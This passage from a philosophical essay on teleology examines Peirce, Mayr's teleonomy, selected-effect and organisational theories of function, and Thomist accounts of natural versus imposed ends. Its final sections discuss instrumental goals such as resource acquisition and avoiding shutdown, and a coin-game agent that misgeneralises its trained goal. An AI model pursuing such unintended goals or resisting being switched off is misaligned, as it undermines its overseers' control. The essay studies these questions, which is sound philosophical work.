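Hulswit's main objection comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who defended final causes around 1900. In Peirce's example, someone who wants an apple pie usually wants a pie of a certain kind, not one particular pie. Peirce concluded that we always aim at a general type of result. A type is not an event, so it does not happen after the baking and cannot cause it backward in time. The objection about backward causation is therefore wrong to treat a final cause as a later event.

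On Peirce's view, every process needs an efficient cause as well as a final cause. A hunter shooting at a flying bird aims a little ahead of it, and his purpose explains why he points the gun there. Once he has fired, physical forces determine where the bullet goes, and it will not turn if the bird does. Peirce compared the final cause to a court and the efficient cause to its sheriff, since the court needs the sheriff to get anything done and the sheriff would have only his fists if there were no court.

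Hulswit uses this against both of Mayr's claims about programs. Against the claim that a program is material, Hulswit argues that the same information can exist in different materials and the same material can carry different information, so the information is not identical with what carries it. Mayr's second claim is that a program works as an ordinary efficient cause. But thrushes that meet a west wind make different movements from thrushes that meet an east wind, and both arrive in the same region. An efficient cause is a particular event or fact, and Hulswit does not see how one could lead to the same general result under such different conditions. Hulswit concludes that programs are good examples of final causes rather than a replacement for them.

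The argument about different conditions is weaker than it looks. A thermostat is a particular object, and it too brings about the same kind of result from different starting points. We can trace what happens on any given day entirely through efficient causes, but to say what many such days have in common, we have to mention that the dial is set to 20. That setting is a fact about how the thermostat would respond to any temperature, including ones that never occur. Hulswit is right that we understand a program by the type of result it leads to. Whether we should call that type a *cause* depends on how broadly we use the word, as it did with the bath.

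Mayr could accept all this and still want to distinguish the thrush from the stone, but Peirce's theory makes that difficult. Peirce was willing to count the law of gravity as a final cause, since it brings things closer to the centre of the earth. He also saw a weak kind of teleology in a gas spreading evenly through its container. Hulswit accepts that all processes are therefore teleological, some only to a negligible degree. The two connected tanks of water would then have an end too. With Peirce's types we can say what sort of thing an end is, but we still need something like Mayr's program to say why a thrush has a goal and a pair of tanks does not.

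### Whether biologists need the word

Hennig thinks Mayr spoiled a useful descriptive term by building an explanation into its definition. If no program in Mayr's sense turned out to control migration, biologists would have to stop calling the thrush's flight teleonomic, even though the bird's behavior had not changed. Hennig also doubts that having a goal for a different reason means having a different kind of goal-directedness. A natural heart and an artificial one have the same function for different reasons.

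Some historians and philosophers of biology would give up the word "teleonomy". In the 1950s it helped biologists distinguish their views from vitalism, the belief that living things depend on a special life-force. Since the 1970s, however, many philosophers have argued that natural selection supports a legitimate kind of teleological explanation, in which a trait exists because of what earlier instances of it did. Anyone who accepts this has less need for a word that avoids association with teleology, and "goal-directed" is enough as a description. The word's users have also never agreed on which systems it covers.

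Other biologists have recently tried to revive it. They argue that living things help to direct their own evolution through their goal-directed activities, and that theories which mention only chance and selection leave this out. Suppose some thrushes began to winter in towns further north, where people fed them. The birds' choice of where to go would then lead selection to favour thrushes with a shorter journey in their program. The sceptics can accept this example as well. They say no Darwinian ever denied that animals' behaviour affects which of them survive, and that biologists can study the thrushes' move as a change in behaviour without calling it teleonomic.

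## Whether natural selection or self-maintenance supplies the end

Somebody has to set a thermostat's dial, and if a thrush carries a program, something has to explain why the program directs it south rather than east. Mayr's explanation was natural selection, but he left the origin of programs out of his definition of teleonomy because, on Nahas's reading, he wanted it to concern only immediate causes. This is somewhat reasonable, because two birds with the same program would fly the same way even if one had inherited it and the other had acquired it by chance.

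A definition that ignores history has trouble explaining how a program can be faulty. Suppose a mutation alters a thrush's program so that the bird flies east in autumn and drowns in the Atlantic. Nahas argues that if the program sets the goal, a changed program sets a new goal, however disastrous. To call the mutation a fault, we have to compare the program with something else, and an obvious candidate is what earlier programs did for the bird's ancestors.

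### Ends without a designer

In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ayala (1970) classified ends by where they come from. Tools and thermostats have "external" teleology, because people made them for a purpose. Organisms have "internal" teleology, because natural selection, which has no purposes, produced their organs and behaviour.

For Ayala, a feature has an end if it contributes to some result and this contribution explains why the feature is there. A thermostat meets the second condition because its makers built it to control temperature. A wing had no maker, so Ayala needed another process through which a feature's effects could explain why it exists.

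Ayala shows what selection can do with bacteria that need the amino acid histidine to grow. In a culture of two to three billion, random mutation should leave 20 to 30 cells resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin. If a biologist adds the drug, only those cells survive, and within hours they have billions of resistant descendants. The biologist then moves these to a plate with streptomycin but no histidine. About a hundred have a second mutation that lets them grow there, and they multiply. The chance of both mutations occurring together in one cell is about 4 in 10 million billion, yet selection in two steps regularly produces cells that have both. Aristotle had argued that coincidence cannot explain why useful arrangements turn up so regularly. In Ayala's example the mutations are coincidences, but which cells the drug kills depends on whether they are resistant.

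Ayala adds a test of utility, which excludes pendulums and falling stones. A feature has an internal end only if it helps the organism survive or reproduce, and only if this help explains why the organism has it. A peacock's display helps the peacock find a mate, while the pleasure it gives people is incidental. Ayala makes an exception for artificial selection. If breeders chose peacocks for their looks, pleasing people would help explain the display, and the end would come partly from human minds, as it may when people train an AI system.

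The word "internal" is slightly misleading here, because selection acted on the thrush's ancestors and not inside the thrush. On Ayala's test, the benefit belongs to the thrush, since migration helps the bird that migrates. A thermostat's warmth helps the tenants, not the thermostat.

### The heart's pumping and its sound

In 1973 Larry Wright, the philosopher who discussed the plankton, proposed what became known as the etiological theory of function, from the Greek word for cause. Put simply, a thing is for a certain effect if it produces that effect and is there because it does. Nahas repeats two of Wright's examples. A watch has a second hand because the hand makes seconds easier to read, and a rifle has a safety catch because the catch prevents accidental firing.

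Taken literally, this seems to reintroduce backward causation, since a heart has to exist before it can pump. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided the problem by appealing to earlier hearts. On their version, the selected-effect theory, a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that led selection to favour them. Among the thrush's distant ancestors, animals whose hearts moved blood more effectively tended to leave more offspring, which inherited the genes for such hearts and passed them on. This thrush therefore has a heart partly because earlier hearts pumped blood.

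Those hearts also thumped, so every ancestor that passed on a pumping heart passed on a thumping one. But the sound was a by-product. An animal with a silent heart that pumped equally well would probably have left as many descendants, but an animal whose heart pumped badly would have left fewer, however loud the heart was. Doctors now save lives by listening to hearts, but hearts existed for hundreds of millions of years before doctors did, so this benefit does not explain why we have them.

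The theory also supplies a standard for malfunction, which behavioural definitions lacked. Diseased kidneys that hold the blood at a harmful concentration malfunction because selection favoured earlier kidneys for holding it at a healthy one. The program that sends a thrush out over the Atlantic is faulty by the same standard.

Wright's original version faced a well-known counterexample, which Nahas mentions. A gas hose leaks, and the fumes knock out anyone who tries to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, yet nobody thinks that is what it is *for*. The selected-effect theory avoids this problem, since the leak does not descend from earlier leaks that multiplied by knocking people out.

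### A heart without a history

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules there form an exact duplicate of a living thrush. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a human duplicate formed this way in 1987, in a discussion of thought and meaning. The thrush's heart pumps like any other, and in autumn the bird flies south. But because it has no ancestors, the selected-effect theory implies that its heart has no function, its flight has no purpose, and its heart stopping would not be a malfunction, which many people find absurd.

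Millikan accepts that the duplicate's heart has no function. For her, functions depend on history, and an exact copy of something need not share its history. Similarly, a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery if it did not come from the mint. The theory is also right that the duplicate has a heart because of the lightning, not because of anything hearts did in the past.

Ordinary mutations raise a similar problem, and defenders cannot dismiss them as science fiction. Before the biologist adds streptomycin, a few of Ayala's bacteria are already resistant by chance, and on this theory their resistance has no function. When the drug arrives, the resistance saves them. Their descendants exist because of that resistance, so in the descendants it has a function. A defender can reply that being useful is not the same as having a function. But the resistance protects parent and descendant in the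 same way, so it is odd to say that it is *for* protection only in the descendant.

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, raise a related objection about organisms with normal ancestors. Selection can act only on organisms that already survive and reproduce. If purposes come only from selection, then what an organism does now to stay alive contributes nothing to its having a purpose. They think this activity is already purposive and that the selected-effect theory depends on it without explaining it. A defender of the theory can agree that organisms maintained themselves before selection had shaped them much, but deny that they did so *for* anything. The two sides then disagree about whether keeping oneself alive is enough to have an end.

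### Whether selection aims at anything

Aquinas compared a thing that lacks intelligence to an arrow, which needs an archer. In an evolutionary account, selection would play the archer's part, but Ayala, like Mayr, denies that evolution has a target. Selection cannot prepare a species for future conditions, and most species that ever lived have died out. It also does not favour a single solution to a problem. Cacti survive drought by storing water in their stems, other desert plants grow leaves only after rain, and others complete their lives in the few weeks when there is water.

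Ayala calls reproductive fitness the goal of selection because selection tends to increase it. This seems a mistake. Variants that reproduce more become more common almost as a matter of arithmetic, and the process has no more of a goal than water settling to the same level in two connected tanks. The selected-effect theory requires only that earlier hearts pumped blood and that this is among the causes of present hearts. An undirected process can meet both conditions, so the theory does not depend on Ayala's claim.

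But other undirected processes might also make it true. Mossio and Bich cite Bedau's suggestion that some crystals might reproduce, vary and pass on their variations. If so, selection would act on them and their features would have functions. Ayala's utility test would not exclude them, since he defines utility by survival or reproduction. But Bedau and Aquinas hold that an end must be good for something, so anyone who agrees with them would still need to know what is good for a crystal before saying that its features have ends.

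The theory fits the thrush better. Okasha points out that if a behaviour leads to a goal and the goal leads to a benefit, selection favours reaching the goal as well as getting the benefit. The autumn flight can therefore be for both reaching Central America and escaping the winter, even if the bird's program contains nothing about winter. This supports Mayr's sentence about the thrush, but it relies on the history he left out of his definition.

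### A machine with nothing at stake

Hans Jonas looked for the source of purpose in the living organism. In a critique of cybernetics published in 1953, and again in a 1966 book, he considered a ship and its pilot. The pilot steers by comparing the ship's course with the intended one. We say that the pilot has a purpose and the ship does not, even though the two work together. If a feedback mechanism replaced the pilot, Jonas thought, a cybernetician would have to attribute the purpose to the whole system of sensors, rudder and the connections between them.

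Jonas objected that the pilot corrects errors in order to get somewhere, not for the sake of correcting them. If the pilot is only following a commander's orders, then the commander has reasons, and the explanation ends only when it reaches something that somebody needs or cares about. The steering mechanism has no such concern. Jonas made a similar point about purpose tremor. The growing swings of the patient's hand are a *failure* only because the patient wants a drink. By the same reasoning, the growing swings of the thermostat with *k* at 2.5 are a failure because the tenants want the room at 20 degrees, not because of anything in the arithmetic.

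Jonas held that organisms differ from machines because they have to act in order to exist. A stone remains a stone if left alone, but an animal must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or it soon dies. In 1968 he wrote that "to be" is the organism's intrinsic goal. He also believed that we can recognise this striving only because we are alive and know it from the inside. Nahas thinks this part of his view is hard to reconcile with natural science. If inner experience is the only evidence, someone who doubts that bacteria have purposes cannot settle the matter by studying bacteria.

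### Organisms that maintain their own parts

The organisational account keeps Jonas's idea that an organism works for its own existence but drops his appeal to inner experience. It goes back to Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 described organisms as things whose parts produce and maintain one another. Kant thought such purposes led to a conflict with mechanical explanation, but Cuciniello (2025), in *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, argues that the modern account makes them part of natural science.

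Mossio and Bich build the account from what they call constraints. A constraint directs a process without being changed by it, at least on the timescale of that process. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up, and a blood vessel directs the flow of blood. Over longer periods, enzymes and vessels decay and have to be repaired or replaced, which other constraints in the organism make possible. The heart drives blood through the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen the heart needs to keep beating.

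Nahas quotes a definition on which a set of constraints is closed if each member depends on at least one other and at least one other depends on it. An organism can meet this definition while taking in food and energy from outside. A car engine does not meet it, because the cylinders direct the expanding gas but the gas does not rebuild the cylinders. The water cycle is a harder case. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and water from the lakes forms clouds again, so each stage helps to produce the next. Mossio and Bich reply that the slope of the ground directs the river and that the water cycle did not produce the slope. Rivers do dig their beds, but the cycle would continue if they didn't.

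On this account, an organism's goal is to maintain the conditions of its own existence. The heart's function is to pump, not to make a sound, because only pumping helps maintain the body and therefore the heart. Today's heartbeats keep alive the body that will maintain tomorrow's heart, so no effect comes before its cause. The duplicate thrush's working heart has a function from its first moment, whatever the bird's history. Failure is harder to explain. An organism must behave in certain ways to continue existing, and Mossio and Bich take this as the standard it is supposed to meet. But a kidney that has stopped working completely no longer helps maintain anything, and its owner may live for decades with the other one, so it isn't obvious why the failed kidney is still *supposed* to filter blood. The selected-effect theory can explain this by the fact that earlier kidneys filtered blood.

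On this account, a thermostat has no goal of its own. If it breaks, the room gets cold but the thermostat stays on the wall. Mossio and Bich object that the cybernetic definition obscures the difference between a thermostat and a system that maintains itself. It identifies a goal with the range in which a mechanism keeps some variable, whether a designer chose that range or the system would perish outside it. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger comes a little closer to having its own goal, since it secures its own energy supply. But it does not make or repair its motor, wheels or battery.

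Not everyone who describes organisms this way thinks that they have purposes. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things as systems that continually produce their own components, and concluded that talk of purpose was dispensable. They thought that once we can say how each process produces the next, a goal explains nothing further. Varela changed his mind near the end of his life, after reading Jonas. Mossio and Bich answer that without teleology we lose sight of the difference between organisms and everything else, but Maturana and Varela had already marked that difference without mentioning goals. It is also unclear which self-sustaining systems should count as having purposes. A whirlpool helps to sustain the flow that sustains it, and Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree over whether such physical systems constrain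 themselves in the required sense.

### The flight north in spring

Behaviour that does not help an organism survive is a more serious difficulty for the organisational account. Salmon swim upriver to spawn and die from the effort. Animals under extreme stress may injure themselves. People smoke, which shortens their lives, and whistle, which has no effect on their survival. Nahas observes that all of this looks goal-directed, although the account allows no goal except continued existence.

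The self-maintenance account fits the thrush's autumn flight well, because a thrush that stayed in a northern forest would probably starve. The spring flight is harder to explain this way, since the thrush could presumably stay alive in Central America without risking another crossing of the Gulf of Mexico, but it returns to breed. The selected-effect theory explains both flights in the same way, since thrushes that returned left more young.

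Defenders of the organisational account can reasonably extend the self-maintaining system across generations, so that breeding helps to maintain it. But this brings their account closer to the evolutionary one, since Mossio and Bich distinguish the two partly by saying that theirs concerns the individual organism and the evolutionary one concerns the lineage.

Other researchers have tried to treat actions themselves as self-maintaining, because an action that becomes a habit makes its own repetition easier, much as an organ helps to maintain itself. Nahas replies that a diner waves at a waiter to get the waiter's attention, not to be able to wave again. The proposal also assigns the goal to the habit rather than to the diner.

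### The agent whose goal it is

Nahas thinks that cybernetics and teleonomy both made this kind of mistake, because a goal has to belong to an agent, something to which we can attribute the goal as its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues looked at behaviour and deliberately ignored what sort of thing was behaving. Mayr looked inside the organism, but Nahas objects that a goal can be physically inside a thing without being that thing's own. A computer program gets its purpose from its author, so a program without an author has no purpose to pass on. Pittendrigh supplied an author metaphorically when he wrote that "Darwin's Demon was the programmer". If we take the metaphor seriously, the thrush is like an artefact and its end is imposed on it, but if we don't, we still have to explain where the program's purpose comes from.

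Nahas wants to start with the organism as an agent that pursues a way of life, and to explain functions by what they contribute to its goals. Nahas illustrates agency with the psychologist William James's comparison between iron filings, which take a fixed path to a magnet, and Romeo, who will find another route to Juliet if a wall is in the way. This approach can accommodate salmon and whistling because it does not limit an agent's goals to survival. But finding another route is what Nagel called plasticity, and a torpedo has some of that. Nahas acknowledges that this kind of approach assumes goals that the organisational account tries to explain, and may not specify clearly enough which things are agents.

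A defender of selected functions has a good answer to the point about authorship, which is that nobody needs to have written the program. The thrush's flight is for escaping the winter because earlier flights had that effect, which helped to preserve the program. This explanation involves no demon, but it does not show that the end belongs to the thrush. Okasha notes that if migration has the goal of reaching warmer places, we can equally say that the bird has this goal, but we cannot always attribute a trait's function to the whole organism in the same way. The thrush's heart has the function of pumping blood, but the thrush is not trying to pump blood.

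The defender might say that an end belongs to whatever lineage the behaviour helped to reproduce. This works for the thrush, but in other cases it assigns the end to an organism that does not perform the behaviour. Some fungi infect ants and make them climb plants and bite into them. The ant dies there, and the fungus sheds its spores from a good height. Selection explains the climb by what it did for earlier fungi, so on this proposal the end belongs to the fungus, even though the ant does the climbing and gets nothing from it.

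## Whose end it is: natural things, artefacts and trained systems

An ant that climbs a plant for the benefit of a fungus uses its own legs to serve another organism's end. Similarly, a homing torpedo steers itself toward a ship that a navy wants to sink. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls such a torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but it isn't so in a Thomist's sense, because nothing in the nature of steel makes it steer toward ships.

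Aquinas knew of no machine that could seek a target, but he wrote a good deal about things that move toward an end because something else directs them. He thought that some of these ends still belonged to the things themselves.

### The arrow and the stone

Aquinas's usual example is an arrow. The target is the archer's end, and he holds that it is also the end of the arrow's motion, because a thing can tend toward an end without knowing it. A falling stone doesn't know where it is going either, and Aquinas believed that God directs it, so it may seem no different from the arrow.

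Aquinas explains the difference in *Question Twenty-Two* of his disputed questions *On Truth*, where he asks whether all things tend to good. A man walking to a place can direct himself only because he knows where he is going. Anything that does not know its end needs a director who does, and the director can work in two ways. An archer drives the arrow without giving it a form that would make flying at the target its own inclination. Aquinas calls such motion violent, meaning that it comes from outside and the moving thing contributes nothing to it. God, however, gave the stone heaviness. Because the heaviness is in the stone, falling is its own inclination, so it in a way goes to its end and is not just led there.

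Interrupting both motions shows the difference. A stone resting on a shelf falls as soon as someone removes the shelf, but an arrow stopped by a board does not resume its flight to the target when someone takes the board away.

In *The Governance of Things in General*, a question in the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers the objection that things like stones need no governor because they can act in only one way. He replies that God impresses this necessity on them, much as an archer impresses a direction on an arrow. But God gives things their natures, whereas people can only add something to things that already have natures, which Aquinas says involves violence. So for him the stone's tendency belongs to the stone and also comes from God.

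### Clocks, animals and timbers

Aquinas, in *Commentary on the Physics*, compares making an artefact to curing a patient. The skill is in the doctor, not the sick body, and likewise no artefact contains the principle of its own making. *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* illustrates the point with an iron knife, which falls when dropped because it is iron, not because it is a knife. Its end as a knife is to cut, and the craftsman shaped it for that purpose.

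In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that animals do not make choices, although they often behave as if they did. He compares them to artefacts that also seem to be guided by reason, such as an arrow flying straight at its target, a clock, or any other engine that people build. He then proposes that natural things are related to divine art as artefacts are to human art, and that animals act in an orderly way because the supreme art has given them a natural inclination to do so. On this view, a young thrush finds its way to Central America without working out a route, just as a clock keeps time without reasoning.

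The comparison does not reflect the distinction that Rosenblueth and colleagues drew between clocks and torpedoes. Aquinas is interested in machines because they display an order that someone else's reason put there.

Later in his commentary on the *Physics*, Aquinas writes that nature seems to differ from art only in being inside the thing. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would become a ship by nature. He concludes that nature is a kind of divine art placed in things, by which they move to definite ends, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to form themselves into a ship. As *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* points out, Aquinas accepts Aristotle's claim that art imitates nature but adds that nature also imitates art, a view closer to Plato's.

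### Whether nature is a work of art

Thomists today disagree about how seriously to take these comparisons. Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, explains the distinction between nature and art by imagining that Tarzan makes a hammock from living liana vines. The vines take root and grow toward the canopy without help, but they stay a hammock only if Tarzan keeps retying and pruning them. Growing is therefore an intrinsic end of the vines, while holding up a sleeper is an end Tarzan imposes on them.

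Feser also says that a vine has powers beyond the sum of its parts' powers, whereas the vines and Tarzan's intentions account for everything about the hammock. In Thomist terms, the vine has a *substantial* form, which makes it one thing of a certain kind, while the hammock has only an *accidental* form, which is an arrangement of things that already exist.

Feser had earlier concluded that God does not relate to natural objects as an artificer, or skilled maker, because they are not artefacts. He wanted to distance Aquinas from William Paley, the English clergyman who in 1802 argued for a divine designer by comparing organisms to watches. Feser objects that Paley's argument treats an organism as an assembly of parts whose purpose comes entirely from outside.

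George (2010), in *An Aristotelian-Thomist Responds to Edward Feser's "Teleology"*, accuses Feser of misapplying the idea that natural things have ends within them. According to George, Feser writes as if human action were no model at all for how nature acts for ends, and he overlooks striking similarities between Paley's argument and the Fifth Way. George also argues that Feser undermines the Fifth Way by making it depend on *intrinsic* ends when it needs only ends. Aquinas's example of the arrow gives this last point some support, because the arrow's end is imposed on it.

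*St. Thomas Aquinas on Intelligent Design* (Koons and Gage, 2012) replies to Feser and other Thomist critics of the Intelligent Design movement, which claims that living things show empirical signs of deliberate design. Koons and Gage cite the passage about clocks, and another in which Aquinas compares the whole of nature to an artefact of the divine mind. They also argue that the form of a species must come from outside it. Frogs can produce tadpoles, but they cannot have created the form of a frog, because they would then have created their own. For Aquinas, that form comes from an idea in God's mind, as the form of a soapbox car comes from an idea in the mind of the boy who builds it.

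Koons and Gage add that nothing can have a real end without an intelligent cause. This is hard to reconcile with Koons's view elsewhere that a purpose without a designer is not a contradiction.

The Dominican theologian Gaine gave a more conciliatory reply in *God is an Artificer* (2016). He shows that Aquinas repeatedly called God an artificer and even wrote that natural things are, in a certain way, God's artefacts. But Aquinas meant this as an analogy. A carpenter gives an accidental form to wood that already exists, whereas God makes things from nothing and gives them their substantial forms, so he can produce artefacts that have intrinsic ends. Gaine therefore thinks one can call God an artificer without accepting Paley's argument.

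Gaine is clearly right about what Aquinas wrote. Feser's distinction between the vine and the hammock still holds, however, because Gaine agrees that the vine has ends of its own and that human makers cannot give a hammock any. Both think a thrush flies south for an end of its own, but they disagree about whether we should also describe the thrush as a work of art.

### A machine that regulates itself

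Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals. One expands more than the other as the room warms, so the strip bends and opens a switch that turns off the heater. Every part does what its nature inclines it to do. Nothing drives the strip as an archer drives an arrow, and if someone holds it straight, it bends again when they let go. In these respects the thermostat is more like the stone than the arrow, but neither metal has any tendency toward a comfortable room.

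For Feser, the thermostat is like the hammock. The strip has an intrinsic tendency to bend when heated, but the manufacturer and the tenant impose the end of keeping the room at 20 degrees. Feedback does not change this, because it is only one more way of arranging the parts. A torpedo that adjusts its course a hundred times is therefore no closer to having an end of its own than one that travels in a straight line.

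On Gaine's view, or Koons and Gage's, the engineer's work has more in common with God's. An engineer who puts a homing mechanism into a torpedo gives it something within itself by which it moves toward its target, even when the people who launched it are no longer attending to it. This resembles what Aquinas imagined a shipbuilder doing for the timbers. But the engineer has only rearranged materials that already had natures, so the torpedo's end is still imposed.

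Aquinas's own tests are less decisive. In *Question Twenty-Two* he says that an inclination is natural if the thing has received "some form" by which the inclination belongs to it, giving heaviness as an example. Heaviness is a quality of the stone, not its substantial form, so one could argue that a homing mechanism is enough to make a torpedo's inclination natural. A Thomist would reply that the stone's heaviness follows from what the stone is, while the torpedo's steel would still be steel without the mechanism.

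The same question includes Plato's argument that nobody can seek what he does not know. Someone looking for a runaway slave without knowing what the slave looks like could not tell when he had found him. Aquinas answers that only a thing that directs itself has to know when it has reached its end. A falling stone does not need to detect that it has reached the ground, but a thermostat does detect when the room reaches 20 degrees, and it responds. It therefore does part of what Aquinas expected of things that direct themselves, though it has no knowledge of an end. Aquinas could say that the tenant supplied the knowledge by setting the dial. That explains why the target is 20 degrees, but not how the thermostat detects that the room has reached it, which can happen while the tenant is asleep.

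Both sides have to accept that having a maker does not by itself prevent a thing from having ends of its own. For Gaine, every natural thing has a maker. Feser (2015), in *Aristotle watches Blade Runner*, comes to much the same conclusion about replicants, the manufactured people in the film, by separating what they are from where they came from. If replicants have only accidental forms, he says, they are in the same class as clocks and toasters, and their apparent reasoning is a projection of their programmers. But if they are unified organisms with substantial forms, they are human beings with a very unusual origin.

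### Trained systems as complex artefacts

Fourie applies Aristotle's distinction to advanced AI systems and classifies them as complex artefacts. Silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, but nothing in its nature inclines it to serve users or maximise a reward. People impose these ends through design, training and deployment, and they do so at several levels. Chips are the material of a computing system, which is the material of a trained model, which is the material of a service that an institution runs. The ends at different levels can conflict, as when a company sells a service for a purpose that the model's trainers did not have in mind.

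Fourie uses this account to explain instrumental goals, aims that help with many other goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. Alignment researchers worry that capable systems will pursue them without being asked to. Fourie traces some of these goals to hypothetical necessity, Aristotle's name for the conditional necessity that Aquinas discussed. A bed for sleeping on has to be stable and roughly horizontal, even though wood has no tendency to be either. Similarly, a system rewarded in training for planning far ahead, then used where resources are scarce, may have to acquire resources to achieve what its users want, even if no designer specified that goal.

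Other instrumental goals arise by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Each had a reason for going, but neither went in order to meet the other. In an AI system, the training data, a user's request and some feature of the computer network might together produce behaviour no one planned. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals, for instance by shortening the period over which a system plans, rather than expect to remove them like software bugs.

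The comparison with the bed is helpful but proves less than Fourie suggests. Hypothetical necessity means that certain things must be in place if an end is to be reached, not that anything will put them there. A bed has to be level, but it becomes level because a carpenter knows this and makes it so. An AI system needs some counterpart to the carpenter. Training can provide one by reinforcing whatever behaviour leads to reward, but training is an efficient cause, which hypothetical necessity does not supply. Resources are also not always necessary, since a system may have several ways to do its job, only some of which require more computing power or money. How far instrumental goals are inevitable therefore depends on the task and the training, as Fourie's own proposal to shorten planning periods implies.

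Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI*, also regards the ends of AI systems as extrinsic, and calls them "teleonomic", Mayr's word, because an externally imposed program directs the system. He considers whether a system could develop new dispositions that amount to rudimentary ends in Aristotle's sense. He answers that these would still derive from ends that engineers introduced, and that an AI system is a sophisticated collection of parts without the unity of a natural thing.

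Tabaczek's first reason is the weaker one, because on Aquinas's view the stone's heaviness also comes from someone else and is still the stone's own. Only the second reason, about unity, distinguishes an AI system from the stone.

The European Conservative's *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture* considers whether an artefact could ever have such unity. It cites Michael Rota's observation that Aquinas ascribes a substantial form to bread. People make bread by guiding natural processes in the dough, and the ingredients turn into something new, as hydrogen and oxygen do when they form water. The bricks and beams of a house, by contrast, remain bricks and beams. By analogy, the essay suggests that people might make an AI system with a substantial form if its structure came from the natural processes of its parts, perhaps in an organic or quantum computer.

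People who train a neural network set up the conditions and let a process run, much as a baker leaves dough in the oven, rather than writing out what the network will do. But training changes a long list of numbers, which someone could copy to a computer with different chips. It does not transform the silicon as baking transforms the flour. Judged by the same standard as bread, the trained network has no more unity than the untrained one, so most Thomists would probably still count it as an artefact.

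### When nobody intended the end

If the agent in the coin game is an artefact, we would expect a maker or user to have imposed all its ends. Yet no maker or user directed it to the far right.

Aquinas did not have to face this difficulty. In *Question Twenty-Two* he says that when one thing directs another, the thing directed is inclined to what the director intends. He needs this premise to show that natural things, which God directs, are inclined to what God wills. The premise may be safe for a director who cannot fail, but a human archer can miss and send the arrow somewhere nobody intended.

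But we would not say that a stray arrow's end is the tree it hits, only that it missed its target. The agent also fails to reach the coin, but it jumps over obstacles to get to the far right and does the same in the next level. If an arrow repeatedly flew around other trees to hit an oak, a bad shot would not be enough to explain it.

In the coin game, the trainers rewarded the agent for what they intended it to do, which was to get the coin, so neither the reward nor their intention can have been the source of the unintended end. If they had rewarded it for moving right, thinking that this would work just as well, Fourie could say that they imposed one end through training while intending another. Alignment researchers call this kind of mismatch reward misspecification.

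A defender of the division can reply that running right is a by-product of the end the trainers did impose. In the training levels, running right was hypothetically necessary for getting the coin, as a level surface is for a bed, and training reinforced it for the sake of the coin. This explains where the tendency came from, and it fits Fourie's point that imposed ends bring unplanned behaviour. But it explains the tendency as a *means*, and once someone moves the coin, running right does not help to get it and may carry the agent past it. A by-product is also not usually an end; the heart, for example, does not adjust its beat in order to thump.

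The defender might loosen the definition and say that an end is imposed if it results from what the makers did, whether or not they intended it. Feser's comparison between purposes and meanings seems to help the defender. Feser, following the philosopher John Searle, holds that a sentence has meaning only because people have conventions for using words. Suppose a printer accidentally omits "not" from the notice "Swimming is not safe". The notice now means that swimming is safe, and this meaning is derived from human minds even though nobody intended it.

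English speakers' shared conventions give the misprinted notice its meaning, whatever the printer wanted. It is difficult to find an equivalent in the coin game, where the only relevant human purposes all have the coin as their goal. And if being caused by a maker is enough to make an end imposed, then the heaviness that God gave the stone is imposed too, and there is no distinction left between nature and art.

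It may be better to treat the agent's tendency as an accident, like the meeting in the market. The people who placed the coins, the procedure that adjusted the network and the experimenters who later moved the coin all contributed to it, but nobody intended the combined result. Aquinas allows for chance events, and argues in *The Governance of Things in General* that they presuppose tendencies, because an event can fall outside what things tend toward only if they tend toward something. On this account, the silicon and the electricity have natural tendencies, the trainers have purposes, and the agent's tendency to run right is a chance result of their combination.

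Feser's hammock example suggests how this would work. Suppose Tarzan forgets about the hammock, and the dead vines fall in a heap between two trees and hold back a stream. The heap functions as if it were a dam, but Feser denies that it is directed toward anything, because nobody built it for that purpose. By the same reasoning, the agent only behaves *as if* the far right were its end. This keeps the division between intrinsic and imposed ends without positing a purpose that nobody had.

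Aquinas also held, however, that what happens always or for the most part is not due to chance, and the agent runs right in level after level. A reply could draw on his example, mentioned in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, of a person born with six fingers on one hand, which happens outside the intention of nature. The person has six fingers every day, but the extra finger is still accidental. Similarly, training may have gone wrong once and the network may have behaved consistently since. But this reply would fail if repeating the training in the same way usually produced agents with the same tendency, because the tendency would then be the regular result of a definite process.

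The comparison with the dam has its own weakness. The agent jumps when someone puts a new obstacle in front of it, whereas the heap of vines does nothing when someone digs a channel around it and the water flows away. Feser could reply that a thermostat also responds to change and that he does not credit it with an end of its own. But he does say that a thermostat has an imposed end, and the agent has no imposed end for him to appeal to.

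That leaves the possibility that the agent does not fit the division. Thomists assume that if a thing really is directed to an end, either its nature or somebody's purpose directs it. The state of its trained network directs the agent to the far right. This state is inside the agent, stays with it in levels the trainers never saw, and does not match anyone's purpose. It is rather as if Aquinas's shipbuilder had given the timbers a power to move themselves without knowing which power it was, and they had formed a raft instead of a ship.

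A Thomist can resist this by arguing that the far right can be the agent's own end only if the agent is a single thing with a nature, which a list of numbers running on a chip does not seem to be. Reaching the far right must also be good for the agent in some way, at least if Aquinas is correct that every end is a good. These are serious objections to calling the end intrinsic, but they don't show that it is imposed.

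Suppose someone likes how the agent runs and enters it in a competition to reach the far right as fast as possible. By the usual standard, the agent now has a new imposed end, because that person is using it to get to the far right. But nobody has altered its network, and it moves exactly as it did before, so the imposed end cannot have explained how it ran.

The example suggests that imposed ends are closer to functions than to goals. The trainers gave the agent the function of getting coins, and it performs that function badly when the coin is not where it was in training. That function does not determine what the agent steers toward. In a well-made thermostat or torpedo, function and goal coincide, so people could speak of "the" end of such a machine without distinguishing them. Thomists can keep the distinction between nature and art to say what the agent is for, but they need something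 else to say what it is pursuing, or to justify the claim that it is not pursuing anything.

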